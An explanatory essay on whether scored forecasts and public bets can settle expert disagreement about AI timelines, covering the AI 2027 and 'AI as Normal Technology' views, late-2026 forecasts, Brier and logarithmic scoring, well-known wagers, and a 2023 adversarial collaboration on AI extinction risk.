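# Can future evidence settle expert disagreement about AI timelines?

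## What AI forecasters disagree about and how a forecast is tested

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do any office job as well as the people who now do it. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since the 1950s and have never come close to agreeing. In late 2026, the people who study the question most closely still differ by decades. Some expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, while the median member of one large expert panel expects AI to outperform professionals across all desk work in 2050. Who is right matters for decisions ranging from safety rules to a student's choice of degree. Every forecast includes a date, but whether waiting for that date will settle anything depends on what the forecasters disagree about and on how anyone could tell that a forecast had failed.

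People often treat two disputes about AI as one. The first is about when AI will reach a given level, and the second is about what kind of process AI progress is. One view is that AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, so progress will speed up sharply. This is usually called recursive self-improvement or, at the extreme, an intelligence explosion. The rival view is that AI will spread as electricity did, at a pace set by how quickly firms can build products and people can learn to use and trust them.

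A forecaster's position on one dispute doesn't determine their position on the other. Someone could expect human-level AI by 2030 and still think that hospitals and factories will take decades to change, or believe in the explosion but expect it to start in 2060. In practice, forecasters who expect early dates also tend to expect acceleration, since the feedback loop is a large part of what makes the early dates plausible.

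### The two best-known views

The best-known case for acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI 2027* follows a fictional AI company month by month and tracks how much AI speeds up the company's research, using what it calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time that experiments take. (The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.) The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027. Each system helps to build a better one, and during 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing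 all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called this pace roughly their median guess, but thought that this last stage could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

The rival view takes its name from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They distinguish inventing new methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give a large language model as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals building simple apps with it as early adopters. Because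 the stages run one after another, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject any "fast takeoff". They call this their median outcome but say they have not tried to put probabilities on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis should hold even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems, where redesigning the software cannot remove them. Their view therefore does not depend on AI staying mediocre. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a chart of how much of its research work AI now handles. Narayanan replied by pointing to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects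 people to keep the work that falls between the tasks, because it is hard to specify and so hard to hand over. Kokotajlo's side expects AI to take over that work as well, including choosing which experiments are worth running. The two sides can disagree about this process without naming a year.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts several times during the year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with somewhat more confidence.

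Forecasts then jumped to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median for the automated researcher had been about 2030, according to a statement of his quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

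Their biggest reason was a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year.

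That is a lot to rest on one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public version. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, relays another doubt, that Anthropic's gains may come from its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

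The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the longest current timeline, from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and others. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can do the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation. In each occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

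Newspapers tend to report the 2050 date without its "if". After accounting for the 80% chance that the condition holds, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and it reaches 50% in roughly 2057. These figures are rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 clearly comes from defining the target differently. An automated AI researcher has to excel in one field at one company, whereas the institute's AGI has to excel in law, accounting and every other desk job, and do so affordably. In the same survey that gave the 2050 date, the institute's panel was asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030, twenty years earlier, though a headline might call either achievement "human-level AI".

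The public platform Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, for much the same reason. The first is about a "weakly general" system and includes only tests done at a computer. The second also requires the system to assemble a model car, and the crowd has long predicted that this harder milestone will be reached years after the first.

But differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about as demanding as the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures leave only about 20% for the whole period to 2039. The survey closed in May, before METR's report, and the panel's forecasts may have changed since, but they would have to change a great deal to close the gap.

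Many public forecasts don't define what they predict. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years off and in October 2026 that it might come in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His timeline has shortened, but it's hard to compare his date with the panel's without knowing whether he means the same thing. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more precise before anyone could prove it true or false.

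### Why a timeline is a distribution

A forecast of "2027" or "2050" is shorthand. A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each year, and these add up to less than 100% if the event may never happen. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. In AI forecasts the median is usually later than the mode, because the wait cannot be shorter than zero but could last a century, which gives the distribution a long tail of later years.

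This has caused confusion about *AI 2027*. In the comment thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors explained that it ran faster than their median but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. A reader then pointed out that a writer who builds a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will reach the end too early even for the mode. Suppose that two steps must happen one after the other, and that each has an exponentially distributed wait averaging one year. Each step on its own is most likely to happen immediately, so a scenario built this way finishes at once. But the total wait has the density t·e^(−t), which peaks at one year and has its median at about 1.7 years.

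Treating a probability distribution as a single date also makes revisions look like admissions of error. When Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline, Gary Marcus (2025), in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the change as proof that AGI was not coming in 2027. A year later Kokotajlo was back at 2027. Neither change shows that the earlier forecast was bad, since a forecaster with a median of 2030 may already have given 2027 a fair amount of probability.

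### Scoring a probability

Statisticians have good tools for testing forecasts that are stated as probabilities. One is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question with a deadline, the score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

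Squaring the difference between p and o gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, they should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². They control only p, so they do best by setting it equal to q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Scoring by the unsquared distance between p and o is not proper, because someone who believes 60% would expect the best result by claiming 100%.

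The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. This difference matters for AI forecasts because some of the strongest disagreements are about whether an outcome is unlikely or nearly impossible.

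Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI system will pass some test by next December, another gives 20%, and a system passes. The first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the second gets 0.64. Their logarithmic scores are −0.51 and −1.61. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the outcome was on one view than on the other, is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. The difference between the two logarithmic scores, 1.10, is the logarithm of 3, so the two methods agree. An onlooker who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favour the first by 3 to 1. One who had started at 4 to 1 against the first should now be at 4 to 3 against. If no system had passed, the ratio would have been 0.4 to 0.8, and the odds on the first forecaster would have halved.

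A single question therefore rarely decides much. If 60% is the right probability, a question like this one multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on average, so an onlooker who started at even odds would need about eight such questions to reach 20 to 1. The questions would also have to be independent, and questions about AI seldom are. For example, scores on five coding tests tend to rise together, so multiplying the five ratios would count one trend five times. Forecasters can avoid this by conditioning each later probability on the earlier results, but few do.

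The November jump shows how hard it can be to score a real forecast. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, put the probability that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. If they are right, Kokotajlo's forecast earns a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But a forecaster who expected slower progress would presumably have given the event an even lower probability and scored worse, so the likelihood ratio would still favour Kokotajlo. It also isn't certain that the event happened, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, so they can't be scored.

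### What "settled" could mean

In the plainest sense, a disagreement is settled when people who once stated very different probabilities come to state nearly the same ones. That happened within the AI Futures Project in November. It has not happened between the project and its critics, although the two camps published a joint essay in November 2025, which the AI Futures Project lists as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Such agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than it looks, because people who read the same report and talk to one another can converge on a mistake.

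A dispute could also count as settled when third parties can rank the two sides, even if the losing side doesn't concede. Scores and likelihood ratios can provide this ranking, but only if the two sides assigned different probabilities to the same events in advance, under definitions they both accept. The ranking may be enough for a minister or an investor, who needs to know whom to listen to.

In the most demanding sense, a disagreement is settled when the holders of one view give it up, or when nobody new adopts it after them. This can happen to forecasts of dates, because the dates pass, but a view about process is easier to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is its account of how technology and society affect each other, not any specific impact, so they could reasonably keep the account even if several of their predictions failed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues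 moved their dates later and then earlier again without giving up the feedback loop.

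## The case for settling the dispute with scored predictions and bets

Claims such as "AI will change everything sooner than people expect" and "progress will be slower than the hype suggests" are compatible with almost any future. Advocates of scoring think this vagueness is a large part of why the timelines dispute drags on. If both sides put probabilities on questions with deadlines, every year would bring some results, and onlookers could compare the scores without waiting for anyone to concede. No single question has to be decisive, because many small shifts in the odds can add up to a large one.

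### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments

The best evidence that scoring works comes from politics. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave each a probability. By 2003 Tetlock had more than 80,000 of these probabilities.

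He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts scored about as well as someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. They did little better in their own specialities than outside them. Experts who explained most events by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and the ones journalists quoted most were, if anything, less accurate. Nobody could have learned this by listening to them, because their arguments were fluent and well informed, and many of those whose predictions failed could offer an explanation.

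From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a much larger test, a tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. The tournament included about 500 questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who together made more than a million forecasts and could revise each one as often as they liked until the question closed. The team's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

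Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% kept their place the next year, whereas most would have fallen back to the average if they had merely been lucky. The project also found that about an hour of training in probability made ordinary volunteers roughly 10% more accurate. So forecasting skill exists, scores can detect it within a year or two, and training can improve it.

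AI timelines are a harder case. Nearly all of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study the experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Nobody has shown comparable skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2050. Advocates of scoring reply that anyone with a view about 2050 should also have expectations about next year, and that forecasters can be ranked on those. This works only to the extent that a view about 2050 implies something about next year.

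### From a claim to a question

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this as false "in the relevant sense" and gave the number of lines as an example of an irrelevant metric. Because Amodei never specified a measure, someone defending him could answer that he meant lines, and neither side could win the argument.

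To make the claim resolvable, the question writer first has to define the event, since "the code" could mean all the code in the world or the code at Anthropic. One workable definition is that AI generates at least 90% of the lines that engineers at five named companies add to their products in a given month. The writer also has to turn "three to six months" into a single deadline, say the end of September 2025. The question also needs a source for the answer, such as an audit or a survey, and a rule for what happens if nobody publishes the figure.

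Edge cases take the longest to settle when writing a forecasting question. A programmer may accept a line from an autocomplete tool, rewrite half of what the AI produced, or have it generate thousands of lines of test data that nobody reads. The question's writer has to decide whether each of these counts as AI-written code before it makes sense to ask for a probability.

Making a question precise can make it less relevant to what people care about. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch agreed that a crash by the end of 2026 would mean at least two of three things had happened: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, or Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in some quarter. Anyone can check these figures, but they measure only revenue. AI shares could lose most of their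 value, which most people would call a crash, without meeting the bet's conditions.

It also helps to name a judge, and a substitute in case the judge becomes unavailable. In 2022 Scott Alexander bet that image generators would soon learn to draw five complicated scenes correctly. He claimed victory within three months, but withdrew the claim when readers objected. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that he later could not reach the man who had been grading the pictures, and decided to let the bet run to its deadline. The judge's absence hardly mattered, because by June 2025 a new model had drawn all five scenes correctly.

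### What a bet adds

A bet forces people to reveal something about their probabilities. Someone who risks L to win W breaks even, on average, if their chance of winning is L/(L + W). Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one, so his break-even point is 5/30, or 16.7%. If both men want to make money, Ellen must think the chance of a crash is higher than that, and Abramovitch must think it is lower. The bet doesn't show how far either man's probability is from 16.7%, so it carries less information than a pair of stated probabilities.

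Betting makes bluffing expensive, whereas a pundit who exaggerates in an interview loses no money. If Ellen privately gave a crash only a 5% chance and took the bet to look bold, he would lose $3,500 on average (0.95 × $5,000 − 0.05 × $25,000).

Refusing a bet is public too. When Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet against him. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) writes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk answered neither the 2026 offer to bet nor the earlier one. That is weak evidence about what Musk believes, since a very rich man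 has many reasons to ignore a stranger's offer, but readers can now compare the dates in his two predictions.

Even people who dislike forecasting sometimes propose bets. The essayist Freddie deBoer says he will judge AI only by what it does now, but he proposed a three-year wager in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* because he thinks nobody takes sceptics seriously unless they bet.

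### Simon and Ehrlich on metal prices

The bet most people cite as a model was about resource scarcity. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would outrun resources and cause mass famine. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper. In 1980 Simon offered to bet on the price of any raw materials Ehrlich chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after inflation in September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

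All five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, so Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Many people have since treated the result as settling the whole argument about population.

In *Luck or skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested how much of the outcome was luck by rerunning the bet for every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008. They found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of the time. The actual bet began in 1980, after a decade of high commodity prices, and Simon could easily have lost if it had begun in another year.

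The 60% figure is shaky because the windows overlap. A span of 108 years contains only ten non-overlapping decades, so a couple of booms can produce a long run of wins. The result also depends on how prices are measured. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy responded in 2020 by repricing the metals in hours of work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars, and by that measure Simon would have won most of the windows. This choice helps Simon because wages have risen faster than consumer prices over the long run, though working time is arguably closer to what scarcity means for people.

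Neither man had given a probability, so we can only guess at the likelihood ratio. If Ehrlich's theory implied an 80% chance that metal prices would rise and Simon's implied 40%, the fall in prices should have tripled the odds on Simon's theory (0.6 divided by 0.2). That is useful evidence, but much weaker than the bet's fame suggests. It also has little to do with famine, the important part of Ehrlich's forecast. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen environmental trends, such as global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, and the two men only ever agreed to bet on metal prices, which neither cared much about.

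### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both work on the risks of advanced AI, and they have long disagreed about how it will arrive. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, while Christiano expects fast but fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects before the most dangerous systems appear. In late 2021 they looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which the world's best school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems.

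Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records two forecasts of whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano later took as 16% flat. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, it would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a gold would give Yudkowsky one bit, and no gold would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

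The bet was therefore never going to settle much. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the most likely result was a tiny shift towards Christiano, and the average shift towards Yudkowsky was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Moving an onlooker from even odds to 20 to 1 would take 4.3 bits, or close to 90 independent bets of this kind on average. A question to which the two sides assign 60% and 20% would provide about eleven times as much evidence on average.

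In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access. OpenAI's model and Google DeepMind's system both scored 35 points out of 42, though only Google had entered officially and had its result certified, as The Deep View's *Human wins final battle against AI coders* notes. According to comments under Christiano's post, he confirmed the loss.

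An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. One who had favoured Christiano by 3 to 1 should still favour him, but only by 3 to 2. Neither forecast was good. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A reader who gave 30% in the comments in 2022, which he called just an intuition, did better than both.

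Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight may be too much. Another commenter objected in 2022 that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had spent long on the question, so the result would compare a few hours of thought about school mathematics and reveal little about their theories of AI. Christiano largely agreed and moved his advice about the doubling into a footnote.

He did well to write down beforehand how losing would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, roughly doubling the odds of each. He also listed questions the result would barely affect, including whether progress is continuous in fields that attract heavy investment, which was much closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

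The wording also nearly caused trouble. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before that July's contest. If an AI had first reached gold standard in October, both could have claimed to be right. Christiano discussed the mismatch on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

Christiano had also given less than 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, with a rule for switching to problem 3 when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule looked fussy. But in 2024 a Google DeepMind system did solve problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. It was an algebra problem, and problem 3 was a combinatorics problem that the system failed to solve. (It had also taken far longer than the contest allows.)

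### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

A more ambitious bet is still open. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do or nearly do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others need professional skill, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The hardest include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, all with little or no human involvement.

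Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Nobody needs to have done them by then, but they have to be feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The systems may be adapted to a task, but ten completely separate systems don't count. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months.

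If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Brundage therefore needs a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. Even if AI managed all seven of the other tasks, he would lose unless it also produced the book, the screenplay or the discovery. If the tasks were equally difficult and independent, AI would need about an 89% chance of managing each one for him to break even. Marcus needs a 9% chance of winning to break even, and the terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

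An early copy of Metaculus's forecast page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Beside that forecast, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. They expected considerable progress but still thought Brundage had accepted bad odds.

With about a year left, the odds favour Marcus, though probably by less than he thinks. He wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, and his count is hard to reconcile with an announcement that November by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The tenth task is to convert proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that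 a computer can check. A later clarification reduced it to 20 papers that draw on existing libraries of formal mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Alpöge and Claude produced a formal version of their proof that runs to 17 million lines of code. This doesn't meet the terms, but it makes it hard to believe that the tenth task is still far off.

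It is more doubtful whether the proof counts towards the discovery task. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, could support either answer. He says that he steered the work to the right starting point and that Claude then far outpaced him near the finish. Even if the judges accepted the proof, Brundage would need seven more tasks.

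### Doomsday, small stakes and samples of one

Bets work badly for the outcome that most worries many people in the dispute, because nobody can collect if AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem when they discussed a bet on whether the world economy would double within four years before the end of the world. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked close enough to rule out four more years of growth, but admitted that this was unsatisfying.

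A known remedy is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the deal makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 35% or more. If he would normally pay 5.5%, it makes sense at any probability above zero. So others can infer the pessimist's belief from the bet only if they also know what interest rate he would accept on an ordinary loan, and the optimist has to trust him to repay.

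Long bets also tie up money. In 2022, one trader pushed the Olympiad market from 58% to 40%, thinking the bet was a bargain but complaining that the money would be stuck for years. The trader was wrong about the bargain. If traders can earn more on questions that close next month, prices on distant AI questions may stay wrong for a long time. Scored forecasts avoid this problem because they need no stake.

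Most of the sums are too small to worry the bettors. Marcus and Brundage have promised to make their donations whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Defenders of betting answer that reputation is the real stake, and a bet by the mathematician Daniel Litt is a good example. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI forecaster, that within five years AI would not be able to produce number theory papers fit for one of the field's top journals for $100,000 or less each. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, which on the usual reading means that Litt was at least 75% confident. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, more than three years early. Because he had publicly committed to a precise claim, others could easily see that he had changed his mind, and he may have found it easier to notice too.

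Not everyone responds as Litt did. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records that Michael Vassar, who took the sceptical side of another Olympiad wager, asked his opponent how winning such bets could get people to update their views. Ehrlich, for example, paid Simon after losing their bet but did not change his views.

Advocates agree that a single bet is a sample of one, and their answer is to make more bets. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he would have liked a bigger portfolio of them. Some bettors bundle events for the same reason. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, written in the belief that fears of imminent AGI were overblown, offered even odds in 2022 that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. One of the events was an AI scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A bundle depends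 less on the quirks of any one question, although events driven by the same trend will still tend to happen together.

A portfolio needs questions that the two sides disagree on and that will resolve in time to settle the dispute, and these can be surprisingly scarce. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a bold prediction. They found no clear disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world.

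## The case that the disagreement will outlast near-term evidence

Christiano and Yudkowsky may have been bad at thinking of questions. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic search. It paid people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend two months looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They found a few, but even the best would do little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides.

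The main question in that study was whether AI will destroy humanity, not when AI will match people. The two questions are linked, because a system that arrives after 2100 can't cause a catastrophe before then. But people can agree on a date and still disagree about the danger, so the results apply to timelines only indirectly.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count as evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers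 expected them to put that chance above 10%. Many of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

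Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other camp. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the catastrophe. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one would resolve by about 2030.

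The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. When the organisers asked each camp for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other camp had written. The sceptics left out at least one of the concerned participants' arguments, that survival requires many things to go right, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary.

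Both camps in the study thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 in the sceptical camp. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people and robots to lag far behind software. Evidence about how well AI does desk work by 2030 would do little to test either expectation.

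### How far an answer moves one person

Rosenberg and colleagues first ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their own belief. This has to measure the size of the movement regardless of direction, because the expected movements up and down always cancel out.

In one of their examples, a participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that some crux happens at 20%. If the crux happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe will fall 18.8 points to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise 4.7 points to 29.7%. The average of these later estimates, weighted by probability, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%, the same as the participant's current estimate.

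This is true of any coherent forecaster. Someone who expects their probability to average 30% after hearing the answer already has reason to put it at 30% now. So a question can be very informative even though nobody can say in advance whether the answer will raise or lower their forecast. In this example, the participant's forecast will move by 7.5 points on average, up or down.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured the movement on a logarithmic scale because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of information is

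VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where P(U|C) is the person's belief in U if C happens, and

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is correct, it measures how much a forecaster's logarithmic score improves on average when they state p instead of q. Base-10 logarithms reproduce the study's figures. In the example, D is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

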